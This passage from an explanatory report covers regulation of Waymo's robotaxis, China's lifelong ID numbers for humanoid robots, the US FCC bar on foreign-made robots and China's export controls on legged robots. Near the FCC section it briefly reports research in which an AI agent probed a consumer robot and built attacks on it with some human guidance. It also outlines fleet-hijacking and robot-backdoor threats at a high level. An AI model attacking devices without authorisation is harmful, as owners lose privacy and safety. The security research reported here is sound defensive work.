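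The other recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that it followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

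### How would Waymo prove that it had fixed the problem?

Like the June recall, a software update that Waymo made in late 2025 seems to have failed to fix the problem it was meant to solve. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

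Waymo can update its whole fleet in days, but learning whether an update has solved a problem takes much longer, particularly when the problem is rare. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If one in ten used a freeway, 11 incidents would be about one for every 26,000 freeway trips.

If something doesn't happen in n attempts, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n. To show that its new software was better than one incident in 26,000 trips, Waymo would need about 78,000 freeway trips without an incident. A hundred test cars, each making 20 trips a day, would take 39 days to complete them. If there were a single incident, the company would need considerably more trips.

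Waymo can speed this up by deliberately sending test cars to construction zones, recreating closures on a private track and replaying the recorded incidents in simulation. These methods work best for situations engineers already know about. The cars that entered closures in the autumn were running software that Waymo had changed specifically to avoid construction zones, so the company must have missed something in its earlier tests. The DMV's announced conditions don't include a required number of miles or an acceptable failure rate. A public target would make it harder for the department to lift the ban too early and for Waymo to complain of delay.

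If a human safety driver takes over whenever a lane looks doubtful, engineers have to work out what the car would have done on its own. Using a safety driver is still the right way to test after two failed attempts, because the driver can stop the car before it reaches the workers.

### Do fines deter Waymo?

Police and parking officers could ticket driverless cars for parking violations long before AB 1777. In 2024, driverless taxis in San Francisco received 589 parking tickets and more than $65,000 in fines, according to Washington Post figures cited in SAN's *No driver, no ticket?*

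The number of parking tickets then rose sharply. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) cites city figures reported by the Gazetteer, a local news site. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 17 July 2026, and the daily average rose from about 11 to 21. The fines for all 8,309 tickets came to $957,008, or about $115 each.

The number of tickets alone isn't enough to establish that deterrence failed completely. Waymo was expanding, and if its San Francisco trips also grew by about 80%, its cars were parking illegally just as often per trip as before. They might also have parked illegally even more without penalties.

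Waymo's fines in San Francisco averaged about $52,000 a month. In November 2025 the company said it was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. If a third of those were in San Francisco, the fines cost it about 16 cents a ride. The time a taxi spends driving around the block looking for a legal place to stop could easily be worth more than that. Passengers may also prefer being dropped at the door, which would give the company another reason to accept the tickets.

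In the terms used earlier, p × F is smaller than g. The city could raise F, or raise p by sending out more parking officers. It could also negotiate with Waymo over pick-up spots, which might help more if the problem is a shortage of legal places to stop.

The freeway ban could cost Waymo much more than its parking tickets. Suppose again that one ride in ten uses a freeway, and that Waymo loses a $20 fare on each. The nationwide pause would then cost it $1 million a week, more than it paid for a year and a half of parking tickets in San Francisco. The actual loss is probably smaller because many passengers will accept a slower route. But a company has a strong reason to avoid a penalty that grows every week until it fixes the problem.

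Even this threat didn't prevent the November incidents. Waymo had already lost several weeks of freeway service in the spring and had good reason to avoid losing more, but it apparently believed its cars were ready. Deterrence can make a company try harder, but the company can still be wrong about what its software will do.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers, going by the company's figures. Potter reports its claims of 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury.

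Raw crash counts, which critics sometimes cite, don't account for how much a company drives or show who caused each crash. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes (94%) recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November, but Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless service in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

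A rate per mile is the right place to start, but it is hard to compare with a human one. Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, so the human figure has to come from similar streets. Driverless-car companies must report even small collisions, while people often don't report theirs, so minor human crashes look rarer than they are, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Injury crashes give a better comparison because people are more likely to report them, and a difference of 82% is too large to explain away easily.

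Deaths are much harder to compare because they are so rare. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. The Assembly analysis counts 61.5 million miles for Waymo from 2023, and we'd expect human drivers to have less than one fatal crash over that distance. A company could therefore drive that distance with no deaths without being safer than people. Waymo's national mileage is larger, but one or two deaths could still change the comparison a lot.

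An overall average can also hide a weakness on a particular type of road. Waymo started taking passengers on freeways only in November 2025, after years of driving on city streets. We can't infer from its record on those streets how its cars will behave near a crew repairing a freeway at night.

Crash statistics leave out near misses too. The closed-lane incidents of October and November hurt nobody, so they add nothing to Waymo's injury rate. If one of the cars had hit a group of workers, the same driving would have been a disaster. Shared software adds to the danger because many cars can make much the same mistake, as seven did on 18 May.

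These points are compatible with Waymo being much safer overall, and I think the evidence for that is good.

 

A regulator has to consider that record, because banning a safe car can put people in more dangerous ones. If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 82% fewer, or about 0.5, a complete ban that moved a million miles of travel to human drivers would cause about 2.5 extra injury crashes. The freeway ban is easier to justify because it removes the specific danger to road workers and leaves the rest of the service running. Some freeway passengers will still switch to human drivers, so even a narrow ban adds some risk.

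### What the company and its critics want

There were six incursions in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and 11 more after the recall, so it is difficult to accept Waymo's statement to reporters that the freeway episodes were "largely isolated incidents". The company's stronger defense is that nobody was hurt and that it voluntarily stopped freeway service in other states.

The industry likes the DMV's rules as a whole. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told CBS News that they give companies a clear and workable path to testing and deployment. He didn't specifically address the notices.

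State Senator Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San Jose, calls driverless cars "unfinished technology" and doubts that the rules will change much soon. His Senate Bill 1246 would limit how many cars one remote operator can monitor at once. An operator with 40 cars could give each only 90 seconds of attention an hour. Operators would then mostly be answering requests for help, and a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone may not send a request.

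Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told CBS News that driverless cars should meet a higher standard than human drivers. A reasonable argument for this is that one decision by a company can affect thousands of cars. But if the standard keeps out cars that are already safer than human drivers, more people will get hurt while companies try to meet it.

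The next dispute is about trucks. The April rules allow driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds in California for the first time. Their manufacturers must test them for 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, though up to 400,000 of each can be driven in other states. In August 2026 the Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued to repeal the truck rules, arguing that the DMV had adopted them through a flawed process. The union has jobs to protect, but its point about weight is fair. It says these trucks can be up to 16 times heavier than a robotaxi, and they would spend much of their time on the freeways from which the DMV has just removed Waymo. The provision that sets the 30-second and two-minute emergency deadlines applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so it doesn't cover these trucks.

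## China's identity numbers for humanoid robots

Police can identify a driverless taxi by its number plate, but a humanoid robot usually doesn't have one. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) mentions a robot that reportedly startled passers-by in Macau in March 2026 before police took it away. Two months later China launched a national system to give every humanoid robot an identity number for life. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested a register of numbered robots, but the EU never built it.

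China is by far the largest producer of humanoid robots. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts the country's output at 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total. The state-run newspaper Global Times (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and that a ministry official expected more than 100,000 for the full year.

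Most of the humanoids MERICS looked at were doing limited jobs in small trials. Those dancing and kickboxing in company videos were seldom acting on their own, because engineers had programmed the moves or a person was operating the robot remotely. When such a robot hurts somebody, a bystander can't tell whether software or a person was in control.

### The platform and the 29-character number

On 22 May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's committee on standards for humanoid robots launched a database in Beijing, the Humanoid Full Lifecycle Management Service Platform, and a specification for using it. The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, comes from the ministry, but SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists senior figures from two leading manufacturers, Unitree and AgiBot, among the deputy chairmen.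 The committee also consulted more than 50 manufacturers, according to *中國2.8萬台機器人拿到「身分證」 出廠到報廢全鏈條管理*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. When companies help to write their own rules, they probably make them more workable, and perhaps milder.

The number is a mix of numerals and letters. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives the position of each part:

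| Characters | Part | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country code | Where the robot comes from |
| 3–6 | Enterprise code | The manufacturer |
| 7–12 | Product model code | The model and its technical specifications |
| 13–29 | Serial number | The individual robot |

Guangming Daily adds that the model code shows when the robot was made and how capable it is. It says the country code gives the robot's place of origin, while humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot* says it gives the brand's nationality. The two would differ for a foreign company's robot built in China. Anyone who comes across a robot on the street should be able to scan its code with a phone and see the manufacturer, model and production date.

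The number also links to a record of the robot's life from manufacture to recycling. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the requirements at each stage. The manufacturer must control quality throughout production. Every humanoid sold or used in China must be on file. A repair company needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then link the number to the robot again and retest the robot. Before recycling, someone must wipe the robot's data and cancel everything linked to it.

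The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) adds that manufacturers must recall robots that share a defect, and that nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped one. Jiang reports in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* that the guidelines also apply to sellers and users. It is much less clear what an ordinary user has to file.

Humanoid.guide reports that in a pilot in Hubei province, the number would also give access to the robot's maintenance history, the kinds of work it has done, and live data on its joint wear, battery and accuracy.

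By launch day the platform had given numbers to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. BGR's *China Has So Many Humanoid Robots* treats 28,000 as the number operating in China, but the country had probably built more than that. If factories made the 40,000 humanoids of the first half of 2026 at an even pace, they had built about 31,000 by 22 May, on top of the 12,800 from 2025. The platform would then have covered a little under two-thirds of the total. Production was rising, so the number built by May was probably lower and the share covered somewhat higher.

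### Whether registration is compulsory

CGTN describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but Guangming Daily reported in June that only group standards existed and that officials were still preparing mandatory ones.

Guangming Daily's account describes the law more accurately. Industry associations and similar bodies issue group standards, which bind only the companies that adopt them. Even the industry standards that Chinese ministries issue are normally just recommendations. The draft regulation *行业标准管理办法（征求意见稿）* (2023) would forbid using an industry standard to impose registration or licensing. So as of 5 December 2026, the specification required registration, but no national law did.

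Even so, large manufacturers effectively have to take part. More than 30 leading companies signed agreements to do so, as did members of a group of 20 cities that includes Beijing and Wuhan. A city can insist on buying numbered robots whatever national law requires. Unitree has already linked all its machines to the platform, 周 reports.

In November the ministry proposed binding rules. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) reports that they would cover every type of robot, including industrial ones, and that the public could comment until 5 December. The coding standard would formally remain a recommendation, but a ministry rule citing it would make it binding in effect.

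According to *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a summary of the draft by the financial news site 中财网, a manufacturer would have to mark each robot before it left the factory, in digital memory, in human-readable text and in a machine-scannable form. Nobody should be able to alter or erase the marks. The manufacturer would then have 20 working days to register the number. If it shipped the robot immediately, the robot could work for almost four weeks before anyone could look it up.

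Manufacturers could normally claim no more identity numbers in a year than three times their previous year's output, presumably to keep them from hoarding numbers or selling spares. That limit looks tight. If China makes 100,000 humanoids in 2026, nearly eight times its 2025 output, many companies would have to apply again for more numbers, with proof of production.

The 29-character format may not last. The November draft divides the code into a manufacturer, a product description, a sequence number and "other", with no separate country code. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) shows that in August the ministry still had to standardise coding rules. The Hubei centre is waiting for national standards before it starts official numbering. For robots sold before the new rules begin, manufacturers would just register their own serial numbers.

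### A fall in a shopping centre

Suppose a humanoid guiding customers around a shopping centre in Chengdu falls on a visitor and breaks her arm. Soha's *Trung Quốc cấp căn cước robot hình người* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the system, explains that falls are a particular danger because a two-legged robot has to keep balancing. A power failure or a software error can bring down a machine weighing tens of kilograms.

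The visitor scans the code and learns who made the robot. The last 17 characters distinguish the robot from thousands of others of the same model. Its file shows that a repair company replaced a knee joint in October, and its log shows that the same knee locked a second before the fall, while the robot was walking across a flat floor as instructed.

The shopping centre now looks blameless, and investigators can concentrate on the manufacturer and the repair company. If the repairer skipped the required retest, it faces liability. If the same joint has failed in other robots that nobody had repaired, the manufacturer probably does, and the platform can find the rest of the robots for a recall. Xie argued for the system on roughly these grounds, saying that without trustworthy real-time data it is hard to tell whether misuse or a defective product caused an accident.

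The visitor may not need to wait for the answer, because China's Civil Code lets someone hurt by a defective product claim compensation from either the manufacturer or the seller, who can then dispute responsibility between themselves. She still has to show that a defect caused her injury, which is much easier with the log.

This is the best case. The manufacturer may never have registered the robot, or the code may be under a uniform or too small to read from a safe distance. To scan it, a witness would have to walk up to a robot that has just hurt someone, whereas they could read a car's number plate from across the street.

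The number also identifies who built the robot, but none of its four parts identifies who owns or controls it now. That information has to come from the file, which may be out of date if the robot has changed hands. The worry in Hong Kong about an anonymous operator in another country would remain, because a person can take control of a registered robot without being named in the register.

Repairs are another weak point, because an unauthorised workshop that fits a cheap knee joint has good reason not to record the work. In June 2026 the ministry was still asking for comments on a plan to write a standard for humanoid repair and after-sales service, 黃 reported in *《駐京專電》工信部就機器人在變電站等多場景應用標準徵求意見*.

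Software is even harder to track. An update can change how the robot walks overnight without changing its number, which stays the same for life. Investigators would need to know which version was running at the time of the fall, and they couldn't learn that from the number.

The manufacturer or the operator is likely to hold the log, too, and either may have to pay. The Cruise case showed California's regulators the risk of a company under investigation controlling the evidence.

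Suppose there is a 90% chance that the robot is registered, and the same chance that its file names the current operator, that the repair is on record and that the log survives. If these are independent, all four hold only about 66% of the time, so roughly a third of victims would face at least one gap in the records.

### The draft ethics standard

On 2 December 2026 the ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, one of them on ethics. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) reports that the ministry was still asking for comments, by 9 December, on a plan to develop the ethics standard. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting is to take 18 months, which would mean finishing around the middle of 2028, and that Unitree, AgiBot and another large manufacturer, UBTech, are taking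 part.

Each humanoid would need a unique identifier that nobody can tamper with. Stan (2026) writes in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the aim is to trace any ethics incident to whoever is responsible. The standard would also set duties for developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

Much of the proposal concerns robots that care for people at home. For instance, UBTech unveiled humanoid companions in June with silicone skin and more than 20 emotional expressions and states. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) puts the price of the premium versions at around $137,000. The proposal would ban robots from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them, and would require users to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance.

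Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots. Global Times reports that they would do so the whole time they were switched on, while Eastern Eye describes an announcement at start-up followed by periodic reminders. The difference matters in elderly care, because a person with dementia may not remember an announcement from that morning.

Some of these duties are easy to check. An inspector can find out in a minute whether a robot identifies itself, but the limit on "excessive emotional companionship" is much vaguer. If a widower talks to his robot for five hours a day and says it has made him happier, somebody has to decide whether that is excessive, and the company selling the robot is unlikely to think so.

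The best-known part of the proposal is a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. A humanoid could still walk, lift and grip with that mode off, so the control would not help someone whose hand the robot was crushing.

Press reports on the nine standards mention no separate emergency stop, though one of the nine covers mechanical safety, the obvious place for such a requirement. A good emergency stop is harder to design for a humanoid than for a factory arm, because cutting the power may drop the robot onto the person it was endangering. The robot would need to lower itself or lock its joints first. Manufacturers that sell to Europe will have to solve this problem anyway, since EU law already requires an emergency stop on most machines. From 29 December, they will also need a Chinese licence to export certain legged robots.

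### Tracking a robot and watching its user

Lifelong tracking helps a manufacturer find the current owners of a faulty batch. It also lets a buyer check a used robot's history without repeating every test, which is one of the Hubei centre's reasons for the scheme.

Tracking should also strengthen deterrence, because manufacturers will expect to pay for more of the harm they cause if more victims can trace the robots involved.

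Some of the claims for the system are too strong, because a number identifies a robot but doesn't restrain it. 聯合新聞網 suggests that even if robots ran out of control as they do in the film *I, Robot*, the authorities could quickly trace who was responsible. That may be true, but it wouldn't stop the robots. In Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026), Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helped to organise the drafting of the specification, credits the standards with "full-territory control" of humanoids. Guangming Daily reports plans for standards on electronic geofencing, meaning boundaries that a robot's software won't let it cross. Those would be closer to real control.

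The main objection is that tracking a robot also tracks the people around it. The number itself reveals little more than a car's number plate does, but the file behind it could reveal far more. BGR expects the system to make a robot's "usage and movements" easier to trace, and a home robot's movements are largely a record of what its owner does at home. Even battery data can be revealing, since an old man whose care robot uses a lot of power at three every morning is probably getting up at night.

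State access makes this worse. Beijing Daily presents the platform as a technical means for "more precise government regulation". MERICS suggests that AI in physical machines could help close gaps in China's surveillance system, and that robot companies may find it increasingly hard to avoid ties to the police and the military, though it doesn't discuss the identity numbers. The proposed ethics standard would require informed consent, encryption of biometric data and automatic safeguards in private settings. These measures would protect users from companies and hackers, but the proposal, as reported, doesn't limit what the police could demand.

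There is no public evidence that officials have used the platform to watch anyone at home. The concern is that it would make this possible once millions of households have a robot with cameras and a permanent number.

Most of the safety benefit is possible with less data. To explain a fall, investigators need the robot's joint positions, commands and software version from the preceding minutes, but rarely a week of video from a bedroom. A robot could keep this short log in its own memory and release it only after someone reports an injury. Collecting live data makes more sense for a fleet of warehouse robots than for a robot in a family's kitchen.

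Privacy rules can also lead to evidence being destroyed. ABC Color reports that the ethics standard would provide for deleting data at the user's request, and for erasing it irreversibly before the robot is disposed of. If these rules had no exception, the shopping centre in Chengdu could scrap its robot the day after the accident and wipe the log without breaking them. A duty to preserve data after an injury would prevent this, and the planned standard on data recording could include one.

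Weak penalties are the more immediate problem. The humanoid.guide article *China rolls out 29 digit humanoid robot IDs for tracking* notes the lack of enforcement details and raises the question of whether the number will become a passive registry or a live requirement. The November draft, as 中财网 summarises it, sets no fine for manufacturers that fail to register their robots and places no duties on owners.

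Losing access to the Chinese market would be a severe penalty for a company like Unitree, which sells openly and has a reputation to protect. It would do little to deter someone who buys a used robot online and files off its identity number. Car number plates can be removed too, but they work partly because a car without one stands out. If every humanoid in a public place had to show a large, readable number, any police officer could spot an unregistered robot, and nobody would need to collect data from inside people's homes.

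## The US bar on foreign-made robots and the fear of hijacked fleets

An identity number helps investigators after a robot has hurt someone. US officials have worried more about someone taking over robots remotely, and on 28 July 2026 the government barred most new foreign-made models from the country. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, can do this because most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone imports or sells them.

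The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and nothing on it can receive a new authorisation. The list began in 2021 with Huawei and four other Chinese companies. The FCC added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and home routers in March 2026. On 27 July, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a national security determination on robots. In its notice, the FCC (2026) concluded that the law then required it to list them, so it didn't weigh the evidence itself.

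### One flaw, thousands of robots

The agencies warned that hostile actors could use robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer" the robots. A home robot usually connects to its manufacturer's servers, which pass on commands from the owner's phone, store the robot's maps and send it new software. The servers must ensure that each owner can access only their own robot. If that check fails, it can fail for every robot of the same model at once.

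Suppose a company has sold 7,000 robots, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of a mechanical fault that makes it dangerous. About seven will go wrong in a typical year, in different places and on different days. Suppose there is also a 1% chance per year that an intruder gains control of the company's servers and, through them, all 7,000 robots. That adds an average of 70 hijacked robots a year, but in most years there would be none, and in a rare year the whole fleet would be hijacked at once. A regulator could therefore learn very little about this danger from a long record without incidents.

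Something close to a fleet hijacking happened in early 2026, when software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to control his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his attempt gave him access to nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, listened through microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) adds that he could see internet addresses, which can reveal a home's rough location. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

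DJI, the Chinese company best known for its drones, wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had found the problem itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. It said its updates had fully fixed the flaw and it had found no evidence that anyone had misused data. DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI also paid an unnamed researcher $30,000 for one discovery, patched a second flaw by late February and promised a broader upgrade. The Romo had three security certifications by the time of DJI's statement, so a certificate is weak evidence that a manufacturer's servers are safe.

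The determination describes a flaw that matches the Romo's in its date, the number of robots and the data it exposed. It also cites two findings about legged robots, both summarised by National Law Review. In April 2025 researchers reported a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs, giving remote access to their cameras and full control of their movements. The second finding, from September 2025, was a flaw, reportedly in Unitree's robots, that let an attacker take over one robot and look for others nearby. The agencies feared a "humanoid botnet", in which each captured robot helps to capture the next. Such an attack could spread without going through the manufacturer's servers.

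Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, examined a Unitree G1 humanoid in 2025 and found that it sent sensor data and information about its own condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. Unitree acknowledged security problems that September and said it had fixed most of them and would send out the updates.

The Romo flaw was a mistake, which a patch can correct, but the G1 was sending its data in normal operation. A patch won't help if the manufacturer wants the data or a government can force the manufacturer to hand it over. None of these findings showed a foreign government taking over anyone's robot.

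A hijacking would also make most enforcement steps harder. Police couldn't trace the hijacker from the identity number of a robot that had attacked someone. Stopping the robot might be even harder, because the hijacker could be using the same link that lets the manufacturer halt it. The remote stops in California's and the EU's rules depend on such a link. Without one, a robot would be much harder both to hijack from abroad and to stop. A physical switch on the robot that bypasses its software would still work, provided someone could safely get close enough to press it.

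### Which robots the bar covers

The FCC's term is "advanced robotic device". Mondaq gives the full definition, under which a robot must:

- move over the ground and work at a distance from its operator;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station;
- have a sensor that perceives its surroundings;
- have a network link of at least 200 kilobits per second, by cable or radio;
- use software to control its navigation, perception, data collection or remote commands.

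The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and it includes an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Bluetooth is fast enough to count as a network link, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. The definition therefore covers humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and many robot vacuums and lawn mowers. A three-pound vacuum with a two-pound dock would be over the weight limit.

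The bar does not cover network-connected cars and trucks, trains, underwater vehicles, medical devices or robots fixed in one place, such as factory arms. Waymo's taxis are therefore exempt, though a separate Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles. Drones have their own entry on the list.

A robot counts as foreign unless it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules. To qualify, it must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Components from allied countries don't count as American.

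Suppose a company in Ohio builds a robot dog from $10,000 worth of components, of which $6,000 are American. At 60% American content, the dog counts as foreign. If the company replaces a $600 Japanese motor with an American one at the same price, the share rises to 66% and the dog counts as domestic. It is no harder to hijack, because its software and network link haven't changed. New dogs with the same 66% share would count as foreign again in 2029.

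Mass-market robots may face an easier test. Tom's Hardware points out that the Buy American rules waive the component threshold for commercial off-the-shelf goods, so these robots would only have to be manufactured in the United States. But National Law Review reports that the FCC's guidance applies the 65% threshold, so relying on the waiver would be risky.

### Old models and exemptions

The bar applies to new models. An FCC (2026) fact sheet confirms that people can keep robots they already own and that shops can keep importing and selling any model the FCC has previously authorised. Oddly for a security measure, the decision doesn't affect federal government purchases, although other procurement rules may restrict them.

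Putting a product on the Covered List normally also stops its manufacturer from modifying it. Sidley notes that without a waiver, manufacturers could not have issued even a minor security patch for robots already in people's homes. The FCC issued a waiver the same day. Until at least 1 January 2029, it allows software updates that protect consumers. It doesn't cover hardware, so a manufacturer needs separate permission to replace a flawed chip with a safer one.

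A manufacturer can also seek a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon. It must apply by 1 January 2028 and list its owners, directors, components and software suppliers. It must also explain why it doesn't already make the robot in the United States and give a timetable for moving production there, including planned investment and hiring.

Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the first approvals went in September to Husqvarna, a Swedish manufacturer of robot lawn mowers, and ANSCER Robotics, an Indian manufacturer of warehouse robots. Neither approval has an expiry date, but each depends on the company keeping to its plan. By 26 October five more companies, four American and one South Korean, had approvals, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List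 Conditional Approvals* (2026).

### What the bar prevents and what it leaves open

The bar is a form of incapacitation imposed before any offence. Manufacturers certify their products before sale, so nobody has to watch millions of robots or prove that a particular company has done something wrong. The bar also takes effect early, when removing a dangerous model is much easier because households and factories don't yet depend on it.

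The Decoder reports that the agencies were also concerned that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws. A manufacturer under such a law might know that its robots were open to attack but be barred from warning customers.

But this argument is about who controls a company, while the bar depends on where the robot comes from. Husqvarna needed an exemption for its mowers. A Chinese-owned company could avoid the listing by building robots in Texas with enough American components, even if engineers in Shenzhen wrote the software and sent every update. Sidley confirms that foreign design doesn't disqualify a robot under the new definition. The Department of War asks who designed a robot and its software only when the manufacturer applies for an exemption.

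The bar also applies by model, so it doesn't limit how many robots of an authorised model can be imported. If Americans own 5,000 robots of an authorised model that has a flaw, an importer can bring in another 50,000 with the same flaw. The FCC could withdraw old authorisations, as it has done before. According to Tom's Hardware, DJI disclosed in a court filing that the FCC had revoked authorisations for 14 of its existing products and blocked 25 planned launches. DJI is suing over its listing.

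American robots can have the same flaws. A robot that meets the domestic test needs no security approval under the listing, and its servers could be as badly protected as the Romo's. Attackers also need less expertise than they used to. The security consultancy IOActive (2026) describes research in which an AI agent, given only a consumer robot's name and access to it, looked for weaknesses and built attacks itself, with some human guidance. Manufacturers can use such agents to find flaws first, but the listing gives American ones no new reason to do so.

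A rule aimed directly at hijacking might require independent testers to attack a manufacturer's servers before a robot goes on sale and again after major updates. It could also limit how many robots one account can command and require an off switch that works without a connection. These requirements would apply equally to American and foreign robots. They wouldn't fully protect customers from a manufacturer that betrays them, so there would still be a case for excluding some companies.

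### How much of it is trade policy

Constantin (2026), in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, observes that the order never mentions China, its obvious target. The determination lists dependence on foreign supply chains as the first risk and hacking as the second. Applicants for an exemption must commit to hiring and investing in the United States, which would do little to stop an intruder from reaching their robots. National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* calls the arrangement an "industrial-policy bargain".

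American manufacturers welcomed the decision. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects supporters' statements. In it, Boston Dynamics, whose robot dogs compete with Unitree's, praised the decision as support for both the domestic robotics industry and national security. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations hoped the bar would help American robotics as the earlier listing had helped American drone companies.

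Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li told HotHardware (*US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats*) that the bar protects American developers from price competition. Li didn't expect it to slow China's humanoid industry much, because the Chinese market is large and other countries are still buying. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considered the security case strong and the decision necessary. It said the robots combine constant sensing, remote commands and physical movement, and warned that someone could withhold a robot's updates or switch it off.

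The exclusions suggest that the bar is not purely protectionist. The United States imports most of its industrial robots, so a government that only wanted to protect American factories would probably have barred fixed arms too, but they may be restricted next. The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* reports that on 28 October President Trump found that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threatened national security. He imposed no tariffs and ordered talks with trading partners, with a progress report due in 180 days.

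Congress has considered a narrower approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on humanoid and four-legged robots, would give a security agency a year to determine whether the equipment it covers poses an unacceptable risk, so a review would at least come before the ban. A trade group for makers of uncrewed vehicles supports the bill, but its president, Robbins (2026), told a House committee that restrictions must also come with investment in American suppliers, including suppliers of rare-earth magnets.

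### China's export licences

The Chinese government rejects the Pentagon's claim that Unitree aids its military. But it also treats some robots as a security matter, and from 29 December 2026 exporters will need a licence to send certain legged robots abroad. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* gives separate thresholds for robots that walk and for those with wheels on their legs. Reaching any one of them is enough:

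| Capability | Legged robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with batteries | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jumping distance | 60 cm | 100 cm |
| Height of obstacle climbed | 30 cm | 80 cm |

Robots that work in extreme heat or cold also need a licence, as do some powerful joints. The commerce ministry says it requires licences because armies could use these products for reconnaissance and explosives disposal. It has promised to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to The Standard's *China to impose export controls on some legged robots, related items*.

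The controls generally leave out finished two-legged robots, the type that worries American officials most. *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (Rediff, 2026) quotes Song Zhongping, a Chinese military expert, as saying that humanoids could carry supplies on a battlefield and could be modified into lethal weapons.

Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, said in HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* that China wants to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries. Ma expects the controls to have a limited effect, since many of Unitree's robot dogs are small research models. That forecast is hard to reconcile with press accounts that also list radio communication as a criterion by itself, which would cover any robot dog with Wi-Fi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sees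 the licences as part of a wider effort to control technologies in which China leads.

The controls also cover operating systems and cloud platforms designed for legged robots. If Chinese officials treat a software update as an export, an American who owns a Unitree robot might have to wait for them to license a security patch that the FCC already allows.

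## Armed robots and police robots

US officials barred foreign robots partly because they feared hackers could take control of them. Police forces and armies also arm robots deliberately, which raises the question of who may order a robot to use force and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Dallas and San Francisco

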